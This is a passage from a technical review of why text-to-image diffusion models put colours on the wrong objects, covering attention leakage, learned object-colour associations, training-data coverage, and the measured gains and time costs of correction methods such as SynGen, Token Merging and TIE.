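Rewriting the prompt helped Sana more, and stronger steering helped Stable Diffusion more. Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Sana's text encoder, Gemma, can represent the added instructions better than Stable Diffusion's, CLIP. That is plausible, but Sana's denoiser may instead be better at following instructions about position. Without rewriting or steering, Sana scored 0.314 on prompts about left, right, above and below, compared with Stable Diffusion's 0.115.

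They also tested Feng and colleagues' method, which encodes each noun phrase separately, on both models. If contamination between phrases were the main cause of wrong colours, the method should have helped, but the colour score fell slightly in Stable Diffusion, from 0.379 to 0.359, and sharply in Sana, from 0.680 to 0.476. The drop in Sana may have occurred because the method wasn't designed for that model. The Stable Diffusion result is stronger evidence against contamination as the main cause, although the method only partly replaces the contaminated embeddings.

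PixArt-α, an older generator from 2023, gives a stronger reason to doubt that the text encoder is decisive. It uses a T5 encoder, as FLUX does, but on GenEval's two-colour prompts it scored lower than SDXL, which uses CLIP, and far lower than FLUX. Missing objects explain only part of its low score. A language-model encoder was therefore not enough to make PixArt-α bind colours reliably, and the large gap between it and FLUX is probably due more to their denoisers and training.

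## What goes wrong in the image-generating network and its training data?

An image generator's denoiser can put a colour on the wrong object because each region of the image receives a blend of information from the whole prompt, and the blend doesn't preserve which colour came with which object. The denoiser also learns from its training data what colour each object usually has, and that association can override the prompt.

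Researchers have corrected for both causes in working generators and got the requested colours more often. But the best evidence on blending comes from an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and nobody has measured how many errors each cause accounts for. Neither cause seems unavoidable in denoisers, because small ones trained on simple scenes colour two objects correctly more than 90% of the time.

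### How one region receives two colours

Cross-attention gives each position in the image a weighted average that doesn't record which words belonged together. A position that receives "sphere", "red" and "blue" in effect receives a bag of words, so the colours stay separate only if their attention maps don't overlap.

Here are some invented weights for "a red cube and a blue sphere":

| Position | "red" | "cube" | "blue" | "sphere" |
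|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the cube | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| In the sphere, separate maps | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| In the sphere, overlapping maps | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the map for "red" extends over the sphere, which now receives more red than blue. If the cube also stays red, the result is leakage. If the map for "blue" also falls mainly on the cube, the objects swap colours. If the maps for "cube" and "sphere" cover the same region, the model may draw one object instead of two.

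SynGen's results suggest that such overlap causes errors, since lining up each colour's map with its noun's map nearly doubled Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score. This doesn't explain why a map would land on the wrong object.

Colour may contribute to binding failures by drawing the network's attention to the wrong object. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, added noise to existing pictures and recorded Stable Diffusion 2's attention maps as it processed them. In a picture of an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, the map for the word "carrot" covered the carrot when the prompt said "an orange carrot". When the prompt said "a purple carrot", the map moved to the eggplant. Attention also followed the prompt's colour in pictures of a purple carrot and an orange eggplant.

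The text encoder could produce this effect by mixing "purple" into the embedding for "carrot", which would then match purple regions. But the first picture contains no purple carrot, so the attention had no correct region to match. The result shows that colour can pull a noun's attention away from its object, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with a prompt the model could satisfy.

### Why the first steps matter most

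The denoiser starts from pure noise, so at first no region looks more like a cube than a sphere. The early steps roughly determine where each object will be, and later steps mostly add detail. An early mistake could reinforce itself. If the region that will become the sphere starts to turn red, and attention follows colour, that region may become redder at the next step.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, measured how the prompt's influence changes over time in FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX that makes an image in four steps. They approximated parts of the network with wider layers in which only a few units are active at once. Many of these units, called features, respond to a recognisable concept such as "cat" or "red". The input $h$ to any chosen feature then splits into a sum:

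$$h = b + \sum_i z_i w_i + r$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of an earlier feature, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection to the chosen feature for this prompt, $b$ is a constant, and $r$ covers the raw inputs and whatever the approximation misses. Tracing these contributions back through the layers gives a graph of what influenced the chosen feature.

For 20 features on the image side of the network, 89.9% of the traced influence came from the text side at the first step and 5.4% at the fourth. Mazur and colleagues then tested whether the timing of this influence affects the finished image. They multiplied the activity of the text features for "cat" by −30, which reverses their effect. This removed the cat from 26 of 36 images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

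The slower FLUX.1-dev showed a similar shift from text to image. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text's share fell less, from 91.5% to 36.1%, so the prompt keeps more influence in that model. The intervention tested whether an object appears, but the object's colour might remain changeable for longer.

### When text and image tokens attend to each other

FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image use diffusion transformers, which replace cross-attention with joint attention. The text tokens and image positions form one sequence, and every member of it can attend to every other. With $T$ for text and $I$ for image, the layer computes

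$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\begin{bmatrix}Q_T\\ Q_I\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}K_T\\ K_I\end{bmatrix}^{T}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V_T\\ V_I\end{bmatrix}$$

Cross-attention gives every layer the same prompt embeddings, whereas joint attention updates them at each layer, partly with information from the image. A colour therefore has more routes to the wrong object. The word "red" can influence the word "sphere" inside the denoiser, even if the text encoder didn't mix the two. Red can also pass from the cube's region of the image to the sphere's, either directly or through a text token. A map of how the image attends to the word "red" in one layer would miss most of these routes.

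In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a route of this kind in Qwen-Image. Its text encoder is a chat model, so the software wraps each prompt in conversation markers. Five of these template tokens follow the prompt and go into the denoiser with it. On GenEval's short prompts, they received 76% of the attention from image positions to text. On prompts ten times as long, their share fell to 29%, but each still received about seven times as much attention as the average prompt token.

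The template tokens contain very little information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues averaged these tokens over 100 prompts and used the average in place of the real tokens for 40 other prompts. The object in the picture usually stayed the same.

The template tokens take on information about the object inside the denoiser. Li and colleagues generated an image of an apple while stopping these tokens from attending to the prompt's words, and the apple was largely unaffected. When they instead stopped the tokens from attending to the image, the apple disappeared once they did so in the first two layers. Information about the object therefore seems to pass from the prompt to the image in the first layer and from the image to the template tokens in the second. Later layers can then read it from the template tokens.

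In another test, Li and colleagues copied the activity of attention heads from a run that drew a banana into a run that drew an apple. Copying the heads that attended most to the prompt's words didn't produce a banana, but copying those that attended least did, once about 18% of the 1,440 heads had been copied. These copies included activity at the image positions. Copying only the template tokens' activity disrupted the apple but didn't produce a banana, so the template tokens help maintain the object but don't store all of it.

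Later steps can apparently work with much less direct attention to the prompt. For the last 80% of the steps, Li and colleagues removed the quarter of heads that attended most to the prompt's words, and Qwen-Image's GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 74.7. That score is an average over six categories, so it could hide a larger loss on prompts with two colours.

None of these experiments tested attribute binding, and the apple and banana runs used one object and one denoising step. If template tokens summarise a picture with two objects, they might mix the objects' colours, as the padding tokens in older generators seem to. Nobody has reported a test of this.

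### Red features and a blue cup

Mazur and colleagues looked directly for leaked colours. They gave FLUX.1-schnell the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup" and traced what contributed to an image feature for blue. Most of the influence came from text features for blue, but a few text features for red also contributed, 10 to 100 times more weakly.

To find out whether such features can cause leakage, they multiplied the features' activity by 30 on 16 prompts, each with a red object and a blue one. They generated five images per prompt from different random noise, 80 in all. The blue object turned red in 25% of the images, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%. Multiplying the activity by 100 didn't turn the blue object red more often: it did so in 20% of the images, and the surroundings turned red in 65%.

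This shows that the red features can turn a blue object red when they are far stronger than usual, but not that they cause leakage in ordinary images. To test that, Mazur and colleagues would have needed to weaken the features in images where the colour had leaked by itself, and they only strengthened them. They also report no comparison with other red features, and multiplying almost any signal for red by 30 might redden the scene.

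The traced route is also incomplete. It ends at a feature for blue, so whether the red features raise or lower that feature's activity, something outside the graph must make the cup red. One person labelled the images, and a chat model that relabelled them agreed on 81% of the labels across both strengths.

FLUX can also match words to the right objects, at least for positions, even though a little red sometimes reaches a blue object. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the text feature for "left" contributed to the image feature for red. When the two positions in the prompt were swapped, the feature for "right" contributed instead. Strengthening the "right" feature and weakening the "left" one put the red object in the right half of the image 85% of the time.

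### Colours that objects usually have

A generator can also draw the wrong colour when the prompt names only one object. FLUX.1-schnell often draws a red stop sign for "a white stop sign". Mazur and colleagues traced what influenced the image feature for red on this prompt. Features for "white" reduced its activity, but features that linked "stop sign" with red increased it by more.

They then tried to weaken the association. On eight prompts with unusual colours, they reversed the image feature for red, either alone or with three text features. They chose the three in several ways, including from the graph and by how often a feature was active together with the red one. Each row covers 240 images:

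| Features reversed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red image feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With three often active at the same time | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Reversing the features from the graph more than doubled the success rate, which is good evidence that the association between object and colour helps cause these errors. Choosing features with the graph didn't produce the right colour significantly more often than the simpler selection method, but it damaged fewer objects. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", however, it destroyed the strawberry every time, perhaps because the model recognises strawberries partly by their redness.

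If a prompt asks for a white stop sign and the model draws a red one, that isn't a binding error, because no other object was supposed to be red. But when a prompt has two objects, the same association between an object and its usual colour can look like a binding error. In Sana's picture of a yellow banana and a blue vase, for example, the banana's usual colour may have displaced the blue requested for it, and the model may then have applied the blue to the vase.

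Diffusion classifiers provide a way to measure such associations without generating anything. To classify a picture, the software adds known noise to it and has the denoiser predict that noise under each candidate prompt. It chooses the prompt $c$ that gives the smallest average error:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the compressed picture with noise of level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction.

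Fathi and colleagues built a classifier from Stable Diffusion 2 and compared it with OpenCLIP, an openly trained version of CLIP whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2 also uses. Each picture showed two pieces of fruit or vegetables, and the candidate prompts named one of them, as in "a red strawberry and another object". They used pictures with the usual colours and pictures with unusual ones, such as an orange strawberry:

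| Colours | Model | Correct, one object | Correct, two objects | Chose the other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | OpenCLIP | 95.8% | 11.2% | 86.7% |
| Usual | Diffusion classifier | 77.6% | 21.2% | 64.0% |
| Unusual | OpenCLIP | 100% | 61.9% | 36.1% |
| Unusual | Diffusion classifier | 100% | 61.5% | 33.9% |

With the usual colours, the diffusion classifier chose the other object's colour much less often than OpenCLIP did, but still three times as often as the right one. With unusual colours, the two models did about equally well, and both were right more than half the time.

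Learned associations explain this reversal. Suppose the picture shows a red strawberry and a yellow banana. The word "strawberry" already implies red, so "a yellow strawberry and another object" accounts for more of the colours in the picture than "a red strawberry and another object". When the strawberry is orange, its name no longer implies its colour, so the correct colour word is more useful to the classifier. The prompts strengthen the effect by never naming the banana, so the bias may differ in size for prompts that describe both objects. The two sets of pictures also differ in more than colour, since the usual colours come from real photographs and the unusual ones from an image generator.

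The diffusion classifier's advantage over OpenCLIP is less general than Fathi and colleagues claim. They write that it was more accurate for every other kind of attribute they tested. It was more accurate for shape, size and temperature, by 17 to 23 percentage points, but not for materials, where it scored 7.9% and OpenCLIP 25.9%. It chose the other object's material less often than OpenCLIP did, but mainly because it gave so many unrelated answers.

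Fathi and colleagues also mapped where the denoiser would change each picture to fit the prompt. In pictures with the usual colours, at the high noise levels that correspond to the early steps of generation, it would mainly have changed the object that the prompt didn't name. In pictures with unusual colours, it would mainly have changed the named object.

Researchers ran all the denoising steps on a picture of a table and a round clock. With the prompt "a square table and another object", square shapes appeared on the clock and the table barely changed. The square shapes disappeared when the prompt left out "square". This is leakage in an image the model generated, though it is a single example.

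### Training on every combination, and leaving some out

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small denoisers from scratch on computer-drawn scenes to find out how much the data matters. For the attribute experiments, each scene had a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, giving 100 combinations. The main experiments used no text encoder. The model received one token for the sphere's colour and another for the cube's, so contaminated word embeddings couldn't cause errors.

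The denoisers, whether the older convolutional design or a diffusion transformer, coloured both objects correctly more than 90% of the time at every dataset size, from 2,000 to 100,000 images. The results for the smallest dataset mean little, because the models had memorised almost all of it, but memorisation declined as the datasets grew.

Colour imbalance in the training data made little difference to accuracy, which stayed above 90% when Jeong and colleagues made some sphere colours much rarer than others, following the uneven frequency of number words in web captions. A colour can therefore be fairly rare in training without causing binding errors, as long as it appears in enough combinations.

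Scene complexity mattered more. When scenes contained up to ten objects, accuracy fell for models trained on 10,000 images, though it fell less for the diffusion transformer. The extra objects were copies of the sphere and the cube in the same colours, so the models had no new pairings to learn. The difficulty must have come from drawing and arranging more objects.

Counting was a separate and harder problem. Models that had to draw a given number of spheres did badly with 10,000 or 50,000 images, even though they had no colours to assign. The paper's warnings about unstable training apply to counting; attribute accuracy showed no such instability.

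Missing combinations were the most serious problem for attributes. Jeong and colleagues arranged the 100 colour pairs in a ten-by-ten grid and removed 10, 30, 50 or 80 of them from training, while keeping every colour on both shapes. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as they removed more, and larger datasets only partly offset the drop. Attributes held up better than counts or spatial relations. Uselis and colleagues found a similar dependence on coverage in dual encoders.

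With half the pairs removed, the models tended to get the missing pairs wrong by drawing a similar colour, such as red or blue instead of purple. These errors weren't obviously swaps, because a model that had exchanged the objects' colours would draw the other object's colour, whether or not it was similar to the correct one.

Jeong and colleagues ran a related test with ten kinds of more realistic object, but left certain pairs of objects, rather than colours, out of the training data. When prompted for one of these pairs, the models often drew only one of the objects or got the second one wrong. Gaps in the training data can therefore cause missing objects as well as wrong colours.

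These experiments suggest that a denoiser can learn to bind two colours to the right objects if its training data includes enough combinations and its input specifies the pairing clearly. Web captions don't reliably meet either condition. Nobody knows how many combinations a commercial generator was trained on, so the results can't predict its error rate.

Tests of finished generators fit the same pattern. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev, on 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together and on a common counterpart for each, written by a language model. A chat model scored each image from 0 to 1 for whether both concepts were present and correctly related. Every generator scored lower on the rare pairs, by 0.07 to 0.15. Scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and from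 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones.

A missing concept also lowers this score, so some of the drop could come from omissions. The drop is fairly small, which suggests that recent generators can combine most concepts they have seldom seen together.

Lei and colleagues found another sign of learned associations when they tested ten generators on prompts that describe a world with altered natural laws. All ten scored higher, by 0.01 to 0.09, when descriptions replaced the names of objects or attributes. A name such as "strawberry" may call up the object's usual appearance more strongly than a description does. The descriptions may also have helped by giving the generators more detail.

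## Which fixes for image generators work, and at what cost?

The best-tested way to keep an image generator from putting attributes on the wrong object, without retraining it, is to steer its attention maps during generation. One such method, SynGen, reduced misplaced attributes by 36 to 65% in human ratings of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, depending on the prompts. It roughly doubles the time per image. Methods like this help much less with some newer generators, which already make fewer of these errors.

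Retraining can improve a generator without slowing it down. But most published gains are in scores that also count missing objects or other faults, and researchers sometimes train a model on the same score they use to test it.

### Encoding each phrase separately

Structured Diffusion Guidance, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2022, tries to stop colours from mixing in the text encoder. For "a red cube and a blue sphere", it works like this:

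1. A grammar parser picks out the noun phrases "a red cube" and "a blue sphere".
2. CLIP's text encoder encodes the whole prompt, then each phrase by itself. The short phrase's embedding for "sphere" can't contain any red.
3. For each phrase, the software copies the full prompt's embeddings and replaces that phrase's words with the separately encoded ones.
4. Each cross-attention layer computes its attention map $M$ from the full prompt, applies it to the values from every version, and averages the results.

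If $V_p$ holds the values from the full prompt and $V_1, \dots, V_k$ those from the $k$ copies, the layer's output is

$$O = \frac{1}{k+1}\Big(MV_p + \sum_{i=1}^{k} MV_i\Big)$$

With two phrases, the average includes three versions of "sphere", only one of which is clean. The method also leaves the attention map unchanged, so it can't do much if the map already places "red" on the sphere.

The gains were small. On prompts like "a red apple and a yellow banana", people found both objects in 34.5% of Stable Diffusion's images without the method and 38.0% with it. Both objects appeared in the right colours in 19.2% of images without the method and 22.7% with it. Among images with both objects, the share with the right colours therefore rose from 56% to 60%. More than half of the increase in fully correct images came from drawing both objects more often.

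Feng and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of images for prompts adapted from COCO captions. People thought the new image matched the prompt better 42% of the time, and the original 36% of the time. When they preferred the new image, better-matched colours were the reason in only 14% of cases.

The method adds almost no computing time and did not change image quality on 10,000 ordinary captions. But its small advantage on colours disappeared when Yamaki and colleagues tested it again.

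### Changing the image to move the attention maps

Two methods from 2023, Attend-and-Excite and SynGen, leave the prompt alone and adjust the noisy image. At each of the early steps, the software runs the denoiser once to get the attention maps and uses them to compute a loss $L$. It then changes the noisy image $z$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$z' = z - \alpha\,\nabla_z L$$

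The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The model's weights and the text embeddings stay fixed, but the adjusted image produces different queries, which produce different attention maps. The denoiser then removes noise from $z'$ as usual. The extra run and the gradient calculation make these methods slow.

Attend-and-Excite, by Hila Chefer and colleagues, is mainly a remedy for omissions. It finds the noun with the weakest attention map and strengthens that map. If $A_n[i]$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to noun $n$, a loss of this kind is

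$$L = \max_n\big(1 - \max_i A_n[i]\big)$$

If attention to "cube" peaks at 0.8 and attention to "sphere" at 0.3, the loss is 0.7, and the update raises the peak for "sphere". The loss does not include attention to "red" or "blue".

SynGen adds the colours. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, use a parser to find each noun and the words that modify it, then compare the attention maps of all these words. They rescale each map to add up to one and define the distance between two maps as

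$$\text{dist}(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (A[i]-B[i])\log\frac{A[i]}{B[i]}$$

This is zero for identical maps and grows as they move apart. The loss has two parts. For every pair of a modifier $m$ and its noun $n$,

$$L_{\text{pos}} = \sum_{(m,n)} \text{dist}(A_m, A_n)$$

$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\sum_{(m,n)} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{1}{2}\big[\text{dist}(A_m,A_u) + \text{dist}(A_u,A_n)\big]$$

Here $U$ is the set of words that don't belong to that noun. Minimising $L_{\text{pos}}$ draws each colour's map towards its object's map, and minimising $L_{\text{neg}}$ pushes both maps away from those of unrelated words.

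Take "a red cube and a blue sphere" again. The parser returns the pairs (red, cube) and (blue, sphere). Suppose the image has only two regions, and the attention maps start out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|
| cube | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| sphere | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| red | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| blue | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The cube is forming on the left and the sphere on the right, but the map for each colour word is closer to that of the wrong object. The distance from "red" to "cube" is 0.36, compared with 0.10 from "red" to "sphere", and the distances for "blue" mirror these. If we ignore the words "a" and "and", $L_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.72 and $L_{\text{neg}}$ is −0.55, so the total loss is 0.16. If repeated updates gave "red" the same map as "cube" and "blue" the same map as "sphere", $L_{\text{pos}}$ would be zero and the total would fall to −1.66.

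SynGen makes these updates in the first 25 of 50 denoising steps. Rassin and colleagues found that updating in fewer steps left many errors, while updating in more steps blurred the images.

### What SynGen fixes and what it doesn't

Rassin and colleagues had people count misplaced attributes and missing objects separately, which most later studies don't do. They used three sets of prompts. The simple ones name a coloured object with another coloured object or an animal, the unusual ones have combinations such as "a pink spotted panda", and the everyday ones come from COCO captions:

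| Prompts | Method | Attribute on the right object | Attribute on a wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.1% | 68.6% | 20.6% |
| Simple | Attend-and-Excite | 81.9% | 63.8% | 1.4% |
| Simple | SynGen | 94.8% | 23.8% | 2.8% |
| Unusual | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 47.8% | 30.4% | 26.2% |
| Unusual | Attend-and-Excite | 52.5% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Unusual | SynGen | 74.9% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
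| Everyday | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 52.7% | 27.2% | 36.6% |
| Everyday | Attend-and-Excite | 56.3% | 26.4% | 33.2% |
| Everyday | SynGen | 63.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |

(The two attribute columns can add up to more than 100% because a colour can appear on both the right object and a wrong one.)

On the simple prompts, Attend-and-Excite almost eliminated missing objects but barely reduced misplaced attributes. SynGen did nearly as well on missing objects and cut misplaced attributes by about two-thirds. This is good evidence that aligning the colours' maps fixes binding directly, not only by restoring objects. Structured Diffusion Guidance, which Rassin and colleagues also tested, left the rate of misplaced attributes at 67.6%.

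On the everyday prompts, SynGen halved the number of attributes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 misplaced, but a third of the objects were still missing, so users would have received many wrong images.

The raters also chose SynGen's images as the most visually appealing more often than any other method's, so moderate steering doesn't seem to make images look worse. SynGen's loss depends only on attention maps, so the method couldn't have optimized for the raters' preferences or an automatic score.

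SynGen needs its parser to match each attribute to the right noun. It also assumes that, to draw an attribute correctly, the model's attention to the attribute's word should cover the same part of the image as its attention to the noun. This assumption is reasonable for a colour that covers the whole object, but less obviously right for a word like "spiky", which may affect only the outline.

### Merging a colour with its object

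If one token represented both "red" and "cube", they would have only one attention map, and the colour couldn't drift onto the sphere. Token Merging, by Hu and colleagues, builds such tokens by adding embeddings:

$$\hat c_{\text{cube}} = c_{\text{cube}} + c_{\text{red}}$$

The sum keeps the pairing because the sphere gets a separate token. The tokens after the last word can carry colours to the wrong object, so the method also replaces them with those from the plain prompt "a cube and a sphere".

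The software then adjusts the merged tokens during the first 20% of denoising steps to reduce two losses. One is the entropy of each token's attention map, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the token's attention at position $i$. Lowering it concentrates the map in one area. The other is the difference between the noise predictions produced by the merged token and by the full phrase "a red cube". Reducing it should remove any trace of the other object.

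Hu and colleagues tested the parts on SDXL, using the question-answering scores from T2I-CompBench:

| Version | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.637 | 0.564 | 0.541 |
| Entropy loss only | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.513 |
| Merging and new end tokens only | 0.658 | 0.583 | 0.544 |
| Merging, new end tokens and entropy loss | 0.753 | 0.678 | 0.580 |
| Full method | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.605 |

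Merging alone did little, and concentrating the attention maps without merging lowered the colour score, probably because a map can concentrate on the wrong object. Combining them produced most of the gain. This supports the idea behind the method, but missing objects also affect the score, so the table can't show how many swaps the method prevented.

Token Merging works for accessories as well as colours. On 50 prompts such as a dog with a hat and a cat with sunglasses, GPT-4o scored the images at 0.49 for SDXL, 0.65 for SynGen and 0.95 for Token Merging. The full method doubled the time per image, from 42 to 83 seconds. Leaving out the second loss cut this to 56 seconds but lowered the score slightly. When Hu and colleagues left out the entropy loss instead, the images had noticeable artifacts.

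### CCG Diffusion

Research on these corrections has continued into October 2026. CCG Diffusion, by Yamaki and colleagues, takes its name from combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a category that describes what it combines with. The category of "blue" is N/N, meaning it takes a noun on its right and forms a larger noun. The parser records which noun filled that slot, and this record directly pairs the adjective with its noun.

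The steering comes from an earlier method, Predicated Diffusion, which treats attention weights as degrees of truth. One of its rules is that wherever "red" is true, "sphere" is false. Suppose "red" has weight 0.5 and "sphere" has weight 0.6 at some position. If we calculate "and" by multiplying, as one kind of fuzzy logic does, "red and sphere" is true to degree 0.3. The rule then holds to degree 0.7, and its loss is $-\log 0.7$, or about 0.36. Other rules require each object to appear and each colour to cover the same positions as its noun.

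Yamaki and colleagues add three things for prompts with two described objects joined by "and". They make the updates stronger, rewrite the prompt to put one object on the left and the other on the right, and add a loss for attention on the wrong side:

$$L_{\text{region}} = -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W}\log\frac{\sum_i M_w[i]\,A_w[i]}{\sum_i A_w[i]}$$

Here $W$ contains the two nouns and their modifiers, and $M_w$ is close to 1 on the side assigned to word $w$ and close to 0 on the other. The fraction is the share of the word's attention that falls on its assigned side.

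On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this gave a colour score of 0.742, compared with 0.715 for SynGen and 0.663 for Predicated Diffusion. On the newer generator Sana, the corresponding scores were 0.807, 0.802 and 0.721, and the difference from SynGen wasn't statistically significant.

The new grammar contributed very little to these colour scores. When Yamaki and colleagues removed all three additions but kept their parser, the scores fell by 0.070 to 0.672 on Stable Diffusion and by 0.083 to 0.724 on Sana. That is almost the same as what Predicated Diffusion scores with an ordinary parser. The gain came from stronger steering and separating the objects. The grammar may matter more for prompts where it isn't obvious which words belong together, such as "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope".

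CCG Diffusion takes 2.2 to 2.4 times as long as the unmodified generators. It also imposes a layout the user didn't ask for, since a cube and a sphere can no longer appear one behind the other.

### TIE

*TIE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the extra time by changing the text embeddings once, before generation starts. The method has one part for missing concepts and one for misplaced attributes.

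The part for missing concepts starts from an observation about word order. In 220 images that contained both requested objects, the second object's attribute was wrong or missing much more often than the first's. Hong and colleagues link this to how evenly a word's embedding spreads over its $d$ entries. They write $p_j$ for entry $j$'s share of the total absolute value and calculate

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j \log p_j$$

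$H$ is 1 for a perfectly even embedding and 0 if a single entry holds all the weight. It is higher for later words and for words that the generator fails to draw. Embeddings with high $H$ also tend to be closer to the average CLIP embedding. When Hong and colleagues rotated embeddings towards that average, the rate of lost concepts rose from 27.3% to 35.7%, while rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. TIE therefore strengthens the dominant directions in each concept's embeddings, and strengthens them more when $H$ is high.

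To bind attributes, TIE moves a colour and its noun towards each other and moves unrelated words apart. For "red" and "cube",

$$\tilde c_{\text{cube}} = (1-a)\,c_{\text{cube}} + a\,c_{\text{red}}$$

and for "blue" and "cube",

$$\tilde c_{\text{cube}} = (1+b)\,c_{\text{cube}} - b\,c_{\text{blue}}$$

The colour embeddings change in the same way. The amounts $a$ and $b$ depend on how strongly the two words attend to each other in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder. TIE makes $a$ larger when the words in a correct pair attend weakly to each other, and $b$ larger when the words in a wrong pair attend strongly to each other.

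Hong and colleagues present this attention as a sign of which words belong together. Correct pairs had stronger attention than wrong pairs in about 97% of comparisons, but correct pairs are also closer together in a sentence. Correcting for distance in two different ways lowered the figure to between 62 and 66%, where chance is 50%. This isn't a serious problem for the method, because a grammar parser identifies the pairs and the attention only sets the strength of the change.

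TIE raised SDXL's colour score from 0.594 to 0.700 and its time per image from 9.8 to 11.9 seconds. It helped much less on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For the large version, Hong and colleagues report separate scores for each part:

| Version | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.777 | 0.612 | 0.752 |
| Missing-concept part only | 0.778 | 0.617 | 0.753 |
| Binding part only | 0.783 | 0.614 | 0.755 |
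| Both | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.755 |

The binding part accounts for nearly all of the gain in colour, as we would expect if it works as intended. But the gain is less than 0.01, which could easily be chance.

### Do these corrections help newer generators?

The next table collects colour scores from three studies. The last column gives the time per image relative to the unmodified generator, where the study measured it:

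| Generator | Correction | Tested by | Before | After | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Attend-and-Excite | Yamaki and colleagues | 0.379 | 0.576 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SynGen | Yamaki and colleagues | 0.379 | 0.715 | – |
| SDXL | SynGen | Hu and colleagues | 0.637 | 0.701 | 1.6× |
| SDXL | SynGen | Hong and colleagues | 0.594 | 0.595 | 2.3× |
| SDXL | Token Merging | Hu and colleagues | 0.637 | 0.766 | 2.0× |
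| SDXL | Token Merging | Hong and colleagues | 0.594 | 0.516 | 4.4× |
| SDXL | TIE | Hong and colleagues | 0.594 | 0.700 | 1.2× |
| Sana | Attend-and-Excite | Yamaki and colleagues | 0.680 | 0.690 | – |
| Sana | SynGen | Yamaki and colleagues | 0.680 | 0.802 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FOCUS | Hong and colleagues | 0.784 | 0.787 | 4.4× |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | TIE | Hong and colleagues | 0.784 | 0.794 | 1.01× |

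The results for SDXL conflict. SynGen helped in one evaluation and had no effect in another, while Token Merging raised the score by 0.13 in one and lowered it by 0.08 in another. SynGen wasn't designed for SDXL, so both teams had to adapt it, and a poor adaptation could explain the null result. That explanation doesn't apply to Token Merging, whose developers built it for SDXL. In each case, the team that reported the better result for its own method also ran the competing methods, and nobody has reconciled the figures. The gains on SDXL are therefore much less certain than those on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

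SynGen clearly improves Sana, though only about a third as much as it improves Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attend-and-Excite gives Sana almost no improvement, perhaps because Sana leaves out fewer objects. Composable Diffusion, an older method, makes a separate noise prediction for each part of the prompt and combines them. It slightly raised Stable Diffusion's colour score but lowered Sana's from 0.680 to 0.434.

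On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no method raised the colour score by more than 0.01. FOCUS, which steers the generator throughout the process, raised it by 0.003 and more than quadrupled generation time. One reason for the small gains may be that the model has few colour errors left to fix, since it already passed nearly all of Hayes and colleagues' colour prompts. Much of the shortfall in its automatic score may therefore be unrelated to binding. Shape and texture leave more room for improvement, but TIE raised those scores by only 0.019 and 0.015.

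All these methods except CCG Diffusion's prompt rewriting need access to the generator's attention maps or text embeddings, which users of a commercial service don't have. Anyone can do the prompt rewriting by hand.

### Replacing the text encoder

A developer can also change the model itself, which takes more work up front but needn't slow down each image. ELLA, a 2024 system, uses a small trained network to connect an existing generator to a language model, whose embeddings replace CLIP's. Hu and colleagues report that ELLA raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 0.375 to 0.691 on colour, from 0.416 to 0.631 on texture, and from 0.372 to 0.494 on shape. SDXL, a stronger generator, went from 0.637 to 0.726 on colour and from 0.541 to 0.563 on shape.

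This is a fairer test of the text encoder than comparing Stable Diffusion with Sana, which also have different denoisers. However, the connecting network was trained on additional pictures and captions, and that data may account for some of the improvement. The scores also don't separate binding errors from omissions. In the same table, SynGen brought Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.662 without any training, so most of this gain on colour is possible without a language model.

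### Writing better training captions

Another change is to train the generator on detailed image descriptions written by a captioning model, instead of only on short captions from the web. OpenAI's 2023 report on its generator DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, popularised this approach.

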